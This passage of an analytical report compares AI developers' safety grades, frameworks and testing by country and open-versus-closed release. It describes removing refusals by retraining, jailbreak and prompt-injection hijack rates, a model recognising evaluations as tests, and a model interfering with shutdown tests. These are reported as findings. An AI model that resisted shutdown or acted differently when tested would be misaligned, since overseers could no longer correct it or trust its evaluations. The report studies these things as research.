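In the 2026 index, seven of the nine companies are either American with a closed graded flagship model or Chinese with an open one. Only the grades of Mistral and Alibaba can help distinguish the effect of release strategy from that of country.

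Mistral's score of 0.33 supports release strategy as the better predictor. It is close to DeepSeek's 0.47 and far below the American average, as one would expect if publishing weights went along with weak safety practice. The table's results therefore depend heavily on whether developers are grouped as American or as Western. Moving Mistral from the non-American group to the Western one cuts the share that country explains from 0.51 to 0.22, which is less than release strategy explains. The evidence that Western developers are more careful than Chinese ones is thus much weaker than the evidence for American developers.

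Alibaba's score suggests that country matters more than release strategy. Its flagship is closed, yet it scored 0.87, practically the same as Z.ai, whose flagship is open. American companies with closed flagships average 1.78, so if the effects of country and openness simply add up, being Chinese would lower a company's score by 0.91. The two Chinese companies with open flagships average 0.68, so openness would lower it by a further 0.20. Country would then explain about four fifths of the gap between American closed and Chinese open developers. But this estimate compares a single Chinese company with an average of American scores that range from 0.65 to 2.66. If xAI were the only American company in the index, then by the same calculation being Chinese would raise a company's score by 0.22.

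The December 2025 edition is a better test in one respect, because every combination of country and release strategy had at least one company in it:

| | Closed flagship | Open flagship |
|---|---|---|
| American | 2.06 (average of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) | 1.10 (Meta) |
| Chinese | 0.98 (Alibaba) | 1.07 (average of Z.ai and DeepSeek) |

Here the two effects are clearly not additive. Meta's score suggests that open weights lower an American company's score by 0.96 points, and Alibaba's suggests that being Chinese lowers a closed company's score by 1.08. If the effects were additive, a company that was both Chinese and open would have scored about zero, but Z.ai and DeepSeek averaged 1.07, the same as the companies with only one of the two traits.

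The most likely reason is that the index mainly separates Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from everyone else. In December 2025 the other five companies all scored between 0.98 and 1.17. xAI, which is American and closed, scored highest of the five, but only 0.05 above Z.ai. Separating the three leaders from the rest explains 0.94 of the spread in that edition and 0.85 in the next. Those figures make the grouping look better than it is, because it was chosen after looking at the scores. But the three leaders are all both American and closed, so their high scores raise the figures for both labels and don't help determine which is the better predictor.

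Among the six companies outside the top three in the 2026 edition, being American explains 26% of the spread in grades and having a closed flagship model explains 36%. A random split would explain 20% on average, so neither label helps much in predicting these companies' grades.

### Evaluations, frameworks and safeguards give different answers

An overall score could hide opposite patterns in its parts, so the next table repeats the calculation for three domains. It classifies companies by the flagship model that the institute graded. The 2026 figures are approximate because that edition gives only letter grades for each domain, which were converted to numbers on the institute's scale.

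| Domain | American or not, 2026 | Western or Chinese, 2026 | Closed or open, 2026 | American or Chinese, 2025 | Closed or open, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Safety frameworks | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Current harms | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

**Frameworks** divide the developers most clearly, and the divide is by country. By June 2026 all five American companies had published a safety framework and none of the other four had. Z.ai and Alibaba received a little credit for their safety teams and for having signed safety commitments, which one reviewer called generic. The 2025 scores help to rule out release strategy as the cause. Meta, whose flagship was open, scored 1.62 on frameworks, slightly above xAI's 1.50, while Alibaba, whose flagship was closed, scored 0.55. Mistral is Western and had no framework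 either, so the grades support the claim that American companies tend to publish frameworks, but not that Western companies in general do.

In **risk assessment**, too, all four non-American companies (Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral) got an F in 2026, and no American company did. The evidence given to the reviewers explains the split. The institute found no mention of tests for whether the flagship models of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral could help with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Z.ai's technical report gave GLM-5's score on a benchmark for finding software flaws, but presented it as a measure of skill, not risk. xAI got a D- for doing rather little, but its model card at least reported tests in biology, chemistry and hacking.

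That division was new, however. Six months earlier, Z.ai had scored 1.50 in this domain, ahead of both xAI and Meta at 1.18, and reviewers had praised it as the only company that let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. Its fall to an F is a large part of why the American label explains 0.76 in one edition and 0.35 in the other. The institute grades each company on its current flagship, so a company can lose most of its grade over one thinly documented release. The pattern depends too much on Z.ai's latest technical report to count as a settled national difference.

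For **current harms**, neither label predicts grades much better than a random split. Z.ai and Alibaba both earned a C-, above Meta and DeepSeek (D-) and xAI and Mistral (F). Much of the grade comes from benchmarks that outsiders run, so it depends less on what a company says about itself. On HELM Safety, a Stanford collection of five tests, including ones for jailbreak resistance and social bias, Alibaba's model scored 0.98 out of 1, just ahead of OpenAI's (0.97) and Anthropic's (0.96). On AIR-Bench, which checks whether a model refuses requests in 314 risk categories, Z.ai's open-weight model came first with 0.94.

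However, the domain measures more than safeguards. The 2026 edition added indicators for serious incidents and military use. Sexualised images that people made with xAI's Grok models, some of them of children, contributed a good deal to the company's F. Reviewers also marked down OpenAI and Google DeepMind over lawsuits about suicides. A company with hundreds of millions of consumers has more chances to be linked to such incidents than one whose models mostly run on other companies' computers, where the developer may never hear of the harm. This probably makes open-weight developers look somewhat better than they should.

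### The index rewards companies that disclose

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are truthful. It does not grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they almost never disclose this.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. These companies have the four lowest grades, averaging 0.58, compared with 1.83 for the five that answered. Whether a company answered explains 0.61 of the spread, more than country or release strategy does under any of the classifications above.

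In the 2025 edition too, the five companies that answered took the top five places, and the three that did not, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, took the bottom three. Between the two editions, Meta started answering and rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh.

Completing the survey affects a company's grade partly in a direct way, because one of the 37 indicators records whether the company completed it, and the answers supply evidence on whistleblowing and internal safeguards that reviewers could not have found elsewhere. But the survey cannot account for the whole gap. A company that takes safety seriously is also more likely to fill in a long questionnaire about it, and both changes of rank had other causes too, namely Meta's fuller safety framework and xAI's scandal over images. Because the grades depend partly on the survey, they are a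 poor guide to what companies that did not complete it do in private, and three of the four such companies in 2026 were from outside the United States.

The panel's views also affect the grades. Axios notes that the institute has long pressed for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A company loses marks if its leaders publicly dismiss such risks, and another indicator is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Reasonable people can disagree about whether these criteria belong in a safety grade, but they mean that part of each score measures agreement with a view of AI risk that is more common in some companies than in others.

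### Norms that fit Chinese companies less well

The institute warns its reviewers that American and Chinese developers are hard to compare fairly. American companies tend to make voluntary public commitments, while Chinese companies more often follow laws, draft laws and government standards. The institute suggests that this may partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary commitments. Since the 2025 edition, it has given reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in each domain.

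The summaries help most where Chinese law is specific. A national standard requires companies to label AI-generated content, and in 2025 reviewers commended the Chinese companies for complying. But the institute found no binding national rule in China on testing for frontier risks, such as models helping with biological weapons. A Chinese company could therefore comply with every applicable law and still have no risk assessment work to report.

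In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk under their own frameworks. The institute observed that American companies were publishing and updating fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of the American lead in frameworks may therefore be legal compliance, as some Chinese labelling is. That would still be an effect of country, but it would not be evidence that American managers care more about safety.

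How the panel treats compliance also affects the result. For Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the index states that the rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment" rather than the company's own leadership, and it criticises reliance on government guidance as passive. Whether the state required a practice should not matter to readers who want to know how safe it is, though it might matter to those judging the company's character.

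It is hard to say how much of the Chinese deficit these norms create. If Chinese companies test for dangerous capabilities and report the results only to regulators, their F grades in risk assessment are too low. Their good benchmark results show that a company can disclose little and still have models that behave well. But the risk assessment domain covers whether a developer checked what its model could do once somebody removed the refusals, and a model's refusal of dangerous requests in a benchmark doesn't prove that the developer did. The grades are also getting old. In the last two months, long after the institute stopped collecting evidence, DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment and adopted a policy of testing models without guardrails.

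### Mistral's objection

Mistral complains that the index favours closed developers by design. It told Axios that its customers decide how to fine-tune and deploy its models and can add the safety controls that suit them. It also argued that leaving safety to a few companies "behind closed doors" is itself dangerous, and that the remedy is open models under independent scrutiny. In eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, Mistral said that the index's framework did not suit its way of developing models.

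The objection has some basis. One indicator covers protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, and any company that releases its flagship model's weights will score badly on it, because others can alter the weights and no reliable protection exists. The index also grades only developers, so a bank that adds strong filters to a Mistral model does not raise Mistral's score.

But that indicator has very little effect on the overall score. If reviewers weight the nine indicators for current harms equally, each counts for 1/54 of the overall score. Raising this one from an F to an A+ would add 4.3 ÷ 54, or about 0.08. Mistral would go from 0.33 to 0.41 and still be last, even if no other open developer received the same correction. Reviewers may have given the indicator more weight. If Mistral's whole grade for current harms rose from an F to the C- that Z.ai received, its overall score would rise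 by about 0.28, enough to pass DeepSeek but not xAI.

Other indicators favour openness. The user privacy indicator gives credit for weights that customers can run on their own computers. In the 2025 edition, publishing weights also counted as support for outside safety research, although two reviewers doubted whether the benefit exceeded the harm for the most advanced systems.

Z.ai is the best evidence against Mistral's explanation, because it also publishes its flagship's weights and it scored 0.88. On AIR-Bench, Z.ai's model scored 0.94 and Mistral's scored 0.40, while every other tested model scored at least 0.77. Mistral also came last on HELM Safety, with 0.67. Mistral's customers may well add their own controls, but Z.ai's may too, and both models were tested on the same questions.

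Openness also does not explain Mistral's F grades in risk assessment and safety frameworks. Meta had a framework and scored 1.18 in risk assessment when its flagship model was open. Mistral could also have explained its approach in the survey, but Tegmark told AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that the institute had contacted the company "many, many times" without getting a response.

Some of Mistral's low score comes from its opinions. Reviewers described it as the most dismissive of frontier AI risk of all nine companies. *A cover for the negligence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the American debate about AI safety had served as a cover for rivals' negligence and that the company would not slow down. The panel marks companies down for this attitude, which Mistral might fairly call a difference of opinion. Dismissing the risk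 is separate from releasing open weights, since Z.ai's leadership endorsed the call to prohibit superintelligence while the company published its models.

Mistral's appeal to independent scrutiny is also only partly convincing. Outsiders can download and test its models, but the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open such releases are, called Mistral 3 "lightweight on openness" in December 2025. Outside scrutiny also produced some of the results that hurt Mistral most, including the benchmark scores.

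These points suggest that the index penalises openness, but by much less than the gap between Mistral's score and those of the leading companies. They also make Mistral weaker evidence that release strategy predicts safety grades than its position beside DeepSeek implies. Another open-weight developer, which had better benchmark results, answered the survey and took a different view of the risks, scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

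### Two related ratings

The nonprofit SaferAI publishes its own ratings of companies' safety frameworks, which it updated in July 2026. These ratings share much of their material with the Future of Life Institute's framework grades. The institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI and received SaferAI's underlying evidence, but its own panel did the scoring. If both rank the companies in the same order, that shows that two sets of graders read the same documents in a similar way, but it adds little evidence about why the companies differ.

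SaferAI's ratings are also of limited use here because they cover public frameworks. In June 2026, the only companies in the index with one were American and had closed flagships. The ratings can show that Anthropic's framework is more detailed than xAI's, but not whether open developers write worse frameworks than closed developers do, until more open developers publish theirs.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, depends less on the panel's opinions about existential risk. First published in October 2023 and again in May 2024, it measures how much developers disclose about their models, so it can help test whether open developers disclose more in general, including about matters unrelated to danger. Like the safety grades, however, it doesn't count work that a company keeps private.

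## What changes when one company releases both ways?

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Alibaba offer the cleanest comparison between open and closed models, because each releases both kinds under the same management and in the same country.

If a company's country and habits affect its open and closed models equally, any difference in safety practice between those models comes from how they were released or how capable they are. The best comparison would therefore be between two equally capable models, or between the open and closed releases of a single model. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 comes close to the second case, because Meta first offered it as a closed model and then published its weights.

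### What OpenAI tested before it released gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025. It had planned to release them in July but postponed for more safety testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI's head of research, Aidan Clark, as saying the standard had to be high because "this one can't be deprecated."

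Until then, developers had often judged how dangerous an open-weight model was by how often the published version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They argue that this method is flawed because an attacker can retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing.

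OpenAI therefore trained versions of gpt-oss-120b for misuse and kept them private. One complied with nearly every unsafe request and kept its general ability. OpenAI trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. It assumed an attacker who had technical skill and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

The company judged the results against its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in which a "High" rating for biology means the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also compared the retrained versions with o3, one of its leading closed models, which it had rated below High. For biology, it also compared them with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

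In biology, the retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 on every internal test but one, where it led by a point. It was generally the most capable of the open models, though often by a small margin. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests with OpenAI. The retrained model roughly matched o3 on these and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model. The extra training did little to improve hacking. The retrained model still scored below o3, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what anyone could already download, but would not significantly advance it.

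SecureBio, the AI evaluator METR and the researcher Daniel Kang examined the method as outside reviewers, reading a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. OpenAI strengthened the biology training, added a test based on laboratory procedures that had never appeared online, replaced an outdated virology test, and tried better supporting software in the hacking tests. It declined an urgent recommendation to use such software in every test because it expected little gain. It also declined another to drop an imperfect test of laboratory troubleshooting from its thresholds. The reviewers improved the evidence, but OpenAI still made the decision to release.

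The conclusion about marginal risk also depended on what Chinese developers had released. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model. Moonshot and Alibaba released theirs during the tests, and once OpenAI included them, gpt-oss no longer stood out. OpenAI had not retrained the Chinese models for misuse, so it probably underestimated their risk, which strengthens its conclusion. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, each can release something slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and argue that developers must also consider absolute risk. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call the standard "a moving target" and object that OpenAI applied it without external oversight.

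### How gpt-oss compared with OpenAI's closed models

The model card compares gpt-oss mainly with o4-mini, a closed model of similar ability.

| Safeguard or test | gpt-oss | OpenAI's closed models in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | GPT-4o's filters for hazardous content, and about half as much material from several biology datasets | The same filters on GPT-4o; no such cut in biology data for o4-mini |
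| Refusing forbidden requests | Within 1 to 2 points of o4-mini on an older test, and mostly better on a newer one | o4-mini is the benchmark |
| Resisting known jailbreaks | About the same as o4-mini | About the same as gpt-oss |
| Keeping to an operator's rules when a user tries to override them | Weaker | Stronger |
| Protections around the model | Left to whoever runs it | Built into OpenAI's service |
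| Withdrawing access | Impossible after release | Possible |
| Retraining for misuse | Biology and hacking | A version of o4-mini |

OpenAI gave the open model nearly the same weight-level safeguards as its closed ones. It did not make up for the missing service-level safeguards with much stronger refusals, and its own experiment had shown that determined attackers could remove refusals. The only new weight-level safeguard, a reduction in biology training data, had no clear effect. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do better in biology because it was trained on more of this data, but it scored about the same as the open model.

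gpt-oss was also worse at following an operator's rules, which matters more for an open model than for a closed one. A business that runs gpt-oss cannot rely on OpenAI's filters and may try to prevent misuse by writing instructions for the model. Users would find those instructions easier to override than they would with o4-mini. The business can retrain gpt-oss to resist particular attacks, an option that open weights give it, but it has to do that work itself.

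OpenAI's testing differed less between open and closed models than its publicity might suggest. It described the retrained versions of gpt-oss as an additional layer of evaluation, but it had already run biology tests on a version of o4-mini, a closed model, trained for misuse, and had made a version of ChatGPT agent, also closed, that did not refuse. With gpt-oss, OpenAI for the first time made a full study of this kind, with outside review of the method, part of a decision about release.

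The form of release did affect how capable a model OpenAI was willing to make available. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent on its own servers while treating the model's biology capability as High. A few weeks later it published the weights of gpt-oss, but only after concluding that even a retrained copy would stay below High. OpenAI could use filters and account bans to limit misuse of ChatGPT agent, but not of gpt-oss.

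OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, also open-weight, which supplies part of what gpt-oss lacks. Heise's *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model* describes two models, in the same 120b and 20b sizes as gpt-oss, that companies can use to classify content under their own safety rules. An operator could put one in front of gpt-oss as a filter. OpenAI has kept its main GPT models closed.

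### Meta's move from Llama 4 to Muse

Meta had a safety framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, when it published the weights of Llama 4 in 2025. In it, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached the framework's "critical" risk threshold and could not be made safe. But Meta published no assessment of Llama 4 against the framework.

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. Programmers could use it only through a private preview for selected partners, so Fortune (2026) judged it more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. About three weeks after the launch, Meta published a detailed account of its tests, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*.

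Meta tested Muse Spark for help with chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and behaviour that could lead to loss of human control. It rated the risks of hacking and loss of control "moderate or lower". Before safeguards, it rated chemical and biological risk "high", because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone carry out an attack. It then added safeguards to refuse dangerous requests, deter persistent misuse and monitor users' activity over time. With these safeguards, it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower".

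Outsiders also tested the closed model. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model it had examined, and Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers two sets of hacking tasks. When Meta introduced Muse Spark 1.1, it said it had issued another report on that version. Meta published nothing comparable about Llama 4's dangers.

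Meta also measured how much its service added to the safeguards in the weights. Attackers seeking help with cybercrime succeeded 9.0% of the time against Muse Spark alone and 8.2% against Meta AI, the finished product, so most of the protection against this kind of misuse came from the model's training. The product also refused more harmless questions about hacking, between 17.6% and 30.3% depending on the mode, compared with 11.0% for the model alone. These figures apply only to the unaltered model. Meta did not test copies retrained for misuse because it assumed that users would not have the weights.

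That omission followed Meta's policy. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its earlier framework, prescribes different tests depending only on how a model is released. For a closed release, Meta considers attackers who use jailbreaks. If it plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, Meta must also consider attackers who retrain it, and must itself train the model in the dangerous field to estimate the most the model could do.

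### Why Meta's framework became fuller

Between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, Meta closed its leading model, new laws required more disclosure, and the model became more capable.

Closing the model is the weakest explanation for the change. Meta's new framework covers frontier models whether they are open, available through an API or closed. Meta promises a report for each new frontier release and expects to update that report if a closed model becomes open. A company that planned to stay closed would have had little use for these rules, and Meta said at Muse Spark's launch that it hoped to open later versions.

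Law better explains the reports. California passed its disclosure law, SB 53, after Llama 4 came out, and Zhang notes that the EU's AI Act imposes similar duties. In the new framework, Meta names changing regulatory requirements as a possible reason to publish further reports, and it promises to give the authorities summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. But a legal duty to report does not determine how many tests a company runs or what it will find.

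Greater capability best explains the new safeguards. Meta added them because Muse Spark had reached the "high" threshold in the company's framework, which would not have required them for a less capable model.

Muse Glimmer, a small model whose weights Meta published in August 2026, supports this. Meta's model card, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, places Glimmer outside the framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta still tested Glimmer's chemical and biological knowledge "as a matter of prudence". It did not test hacking or loss of control separately for the rating, but inferred that both risks were moderate or lower because the stronger Muse Spark had received that rating. The card reports no tests of copies retrained for misuse, though it refers readers to a longer report for details of the evaluations.

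Meta tested Glimmer, a weak open model, less than it tested a strong closed one. If openness alone determined testing, Glimmer should have received more, since Meta cannot recall it. The difference may reflect law as well as capability, because California's requirements apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

The newer framework is longer and more specific than the old one, but not always stricter. Meta previously promised to "stop development" of a model at the critical threshold, but it now plans to "develop with mitigations" and to continue only if it can keep catastrophic risk within acceptable levels. The two policies may lead to the same decision, but the older promise would be easier for outsiders to check.

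### The same Muse model, first closed and then open

Meta has published the weights of two Muse models. Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters and runs on a powerful home computer. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion, according to Meta. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the larger model as Muse Spark 1.2. Fortune (2026) reported that this was Meta's most advanced model on the market when the company promised in August to release its weights.

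Muse Spark 1.2 is the hardest test of Meta's framework, because it succeeds a model that Meta had rated "high" for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Under the framework, Meta may release a model with that rating only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The account monitoring that Meta described in April cannot do that once someone has downloaded the model. Training the model to refuse harmful requests might not be enough either, since OpenAI removed almost all refusals from gpt-oss without damaging the model.

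As an example of acceptable protection against biological misuse, Meta's framework gives a refusal test on which a model must respond safely at least 80% of the time normally and 40% of the time under a typical set of attacks. The score gives some indication of how a closed model will behave for users, but it matters much less for an open model if an attacker can retrain it. PyTorch, a widely used programming library for AI, supported further training of Muse Spark Open from the day of release. Businesses need this to adapt the model to their work, but it also makes retraining a realistic assumption for safety tests.

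Meta says the open model met the framework's thresholds. That could be right if version 1.2 has less hazardous knowledge than version 1.0, or if its weight-level safeguards withstand retraining. The second explanation would need strong evidence, because researchers have quickly broken earlier defences of this kind.

In Meta's tests of the practical obstacles to a biological attack, an unnamed open-weight model scored 56.3%, above Muse Spark's 50.0%. The two tied at 92.0% on the operational steps of carrying out attacks. Results like these would support publishing Muse Spark's weights under OpenAI's standard of marginal risk. But Meta's framework defines catastrophic outcomes as things people could not do without general-purpose AI, so the existence of an equally capable rival does not by itself make a model acceptable.

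The timing of the reports also matters more for an open model. Meta published its full report on Muse Spark 1.0 after the launch and planned to do the same for Muse Spark Open. If outsiders then find a serious mistake in the report, Meta cannot withdraw the open model.

### Google's Gemma and Gemini

Google keeps Gemini closed and publishes the weights of the smaller Gemma models. It appears to document Gemini's dangers more fully than Gemma's. Google tied for the Future of Life Institute's highest grade for risk assessment in 2026, based on Gemini, while Casper and colleagues found little about safeguards in the documents for Gemma 3. The Gemma 3 documents date from 2025, so this comparison may overstate the present difference.

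Google could argue that Gemma needs less documentation because it is less capable. Meta ran several of the same chemistry and biology tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which allows a rough check of that argument. The table gives the percentage scores, with Meta's own pair for comparison.

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | Gemma 4 (open) | Muse Spark (closed) | Muse Glimmer (open) |
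|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.0 | 50.6 | 54.4 | 41.5 |
| Human pathogens | 64.3 | 54.0 | 55.7 | 52.3 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 46.9 | 43.5 | 49.7 | 37.0 |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 90.1 | 85.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 85.6 | 80.5 | 85.6 | 75.2 |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | 89.9 | 75.8 | 87.3 | 80.2 |

Google's open model, Gemma 4, averaged about 65 across the six tests, and its closed model, Gemini, averaged about 71. Gemma scored slightly higher in molecular biology. The gap between Meta's open and closed models was larger, about 62 to 70. The scores come from reports published four months apart, so the test conditions may have differed, and Gemini may have lost points by refusing some questions. Short tests also don't measure how well a model can guide someone through a long project.

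Even so, Gemma 4 is close enough to Gemini that Google could not safely skip biological tests on it. The small gap in knowledge may matter less than the fact that anyone can retrain Gemma 4, whereas a Gemini user has to get past Google's safeguards.

### Alibaba's open Qwen models and closed flagships

Alibaba's published testing seems to differ little between its open-weight and closed models. Özcan and colleagues note that Alibaba and DeepSeek released open-weight models of similar capability to gpt-oss within weeks of its release, but presented no comparable evaluations. A year later, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of dangerous-capability tests for a closed Qwen Max model either.

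Alibaba reported two new safeguards, data removal and extra safety training, when it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November 2026, three months after opening Qwen3.8-Max. Both are weight-level safeguards, so an open model could have had them too. Moonshot had used data removal for the open Kimi K3.1 Pro weeks earlier. The change in what Alibaba reported therefore looks more like a response to greater capability, or to what its Chinese competitors were doing, than a result of closing the model.

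Closing the model did reduce outsiders' ability to test it. OpenAI measured the biological skills of Qwen3 Thinking before releasing gpt-oss. Meta later tested the open Qwen3.6-27B and found that hidden instructions planted by an attacker hijacked it 40.3% of the time, compared with 25.6% for Gemma 4 and 28.4% for Muse Glimmer. As Alibaba's competitors, OpenAI and Meta have an interest in such comparisons, but their tests produced evidence about dangers that Alibaba had not reported on.

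Outsiders have more difficulty measuring the dangerous capabilities of closed models. When Meta tested how well models could manipulate people for a cyberattack, it compared Muse Spark with open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot because closed models refused too often through their APIs. It left Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 out of its chemical and biological comparison for the same reason. Safeguards should make a model refuse, but frequent refusals hide what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Now that Qwen4-Max is closed, Alibaba has more responsibility to publish its own test results.

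### Different safeguards, but not consistently more testing

Across these companies, releasing the weights changed the kind of safeguard more clearly than the amount of testing. OpenAI and Meta left service-level safeguards to whoever runs their open models. The safeguards in the weights of OpenAI's open model were close to those of a similar closed model, but without service-level safeguards from OpenAI, the open model had fewer protections overall.

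Releasing weights openly led to some additional testing. A study of retrained copies was central to OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss, and Meta's framework requires such tests for frontier models before an open release but not before an ordinary closed one. The total amount of testing depended more on a model's capability than on whether its weights were released, as the difference between Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer shows. OpenAI examined gpt-oss at least as thoroughly as its closed models, which is evidence against the idea that publishing weights makes companies careless.

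Safety practice also differed more between companies than between one company's open and closed releases. OpenAI and Alibaba both released open-weight models in the summer of 2025, but only OpenAI published a study of how dangerous its model could become after retraining. Both models were open, so openness cannot explain that difference. The companies' countries, resources or leaders' priorities might, but a comparison of two companies cannot separate these.

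Comparing open and closed models from the same company still leaves one bias, because a company can decide how to release a model after seeing its test results. OpenAI published gpt-oss after judging that it stayed below the company's High capability threshold, but kept ChatGPT agent, which it treated as High, on its own servers. If companies generally open only the models that pass, their open models will look safer than a random selection would. Forcing companies to publish the weights of their strongest models would then do more harm than their voluntary releases suggest.

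## Do open-weight developers in different countries adopt the same safety frameworks?

If open-weight developers in China, Europe and the United States write similar safety frameworks, open release has probably shaped them. If a Chinese open-weight developer's framework looks more like other Chinese documents than like an American open-weight developer's framework, country probably matters more than whether the weights are open.

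In June 2026, open-weight developers in China and Europe had published almost no safety frameworks to compare. The Future of Life Institute graded three companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral) on open-weight flagship models and urged each to publish a full framework. By early December, DeepSeek had published a policy for its own models, and Z.ai had co-written a framework for open-weight developers in general.

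### DeepSeek's policy of December 3

DeepSeek apparently studied severe risks before it had a public policy on them. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* cites a September 2025 newspaper report, based on unnamed sources, that the company had assessed its models' risks to public safety and social stability but kept the results private.

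On the evening of December 3, 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk" in the transparency centre of its website. The document was gone the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网 based on copies that users had saved. The article gave no reason for the removal. Other outlets still described the policy as current, but outsiders cannot be sure that this text is in force until DeepSeek restores or replaces it.

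The policy covers four kinds of risk:

- Cyberattacks, meaning help with attacks on a large scale.
- Chemical and biological risks, meaning anything that makes such weapons easier to design, obtain, release or use.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception that sways large populations or people with great power over events.
- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, lists the behaviours that count, among them copying or improving itself, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power, and building other AI systems on its own.

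For each area, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They ask about tendency because capability alone can mislead. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example of deception, distinguishing a model that could deceive people but shows no inclination to from one that does.

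The answer to the third question depends on how people will get the model. DeepSeek can filter requests made through its own website and API, but not requests to weights that people have downloaded. It therefore approves hosting a model and releasing its weights separately, and a model that passes for hosting may still fail for release. Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek must repeat the tests in all four areas with its service-level safeguards switched off. Removing safeguards can change a model's behavior considerably. In Concordia AI's shutdown tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro interfered far more often without guardrails.

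The company also set up an ethics committee to oversee the policy. Its seven or more members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek decides how strictly to treat a model by comparing it with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the resulting tiers in the most detail.

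| Tier | The model's position in one risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary assessment, including guardrail-free testing |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict mitigation, guardrail-free testing, consideration of a staged release, and the committee's approval |
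| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

A red-line analysis estimates how close a model could bring someone to a red line, an outcome the developer treats as unacceptable. At L2, DeepSeek must also favour mitigations that keep working after release, such as filtering the training data.

A model gets a separate tier in each area regardless of its overall ranking, a rule that TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also highlights. A model could trail its rivals on average and still lead them in one dangerous skill.

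### How a model would pass through the process

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a new model, and testers score it from 0 to 100 against the two reference groups. The numbers here are invented.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 52 | 60 | 78 | L1 |
| Hacking | 84 | 75 | 82 | L3 |

This example assumes that the new model is also L1 for manipulation and loss of control. It averages 68 over the two rows, compared with 67.5 for the open model and 80 for the closed one. An overall ranking would have made the new model a borderline L2, although it hacks better than any model on the market.

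The process would then go roughly as follows:

1. DeepSeek decides whether to offer the model on its own service. Testers check whether filters on hacking requests bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. If they do, the model can go online.
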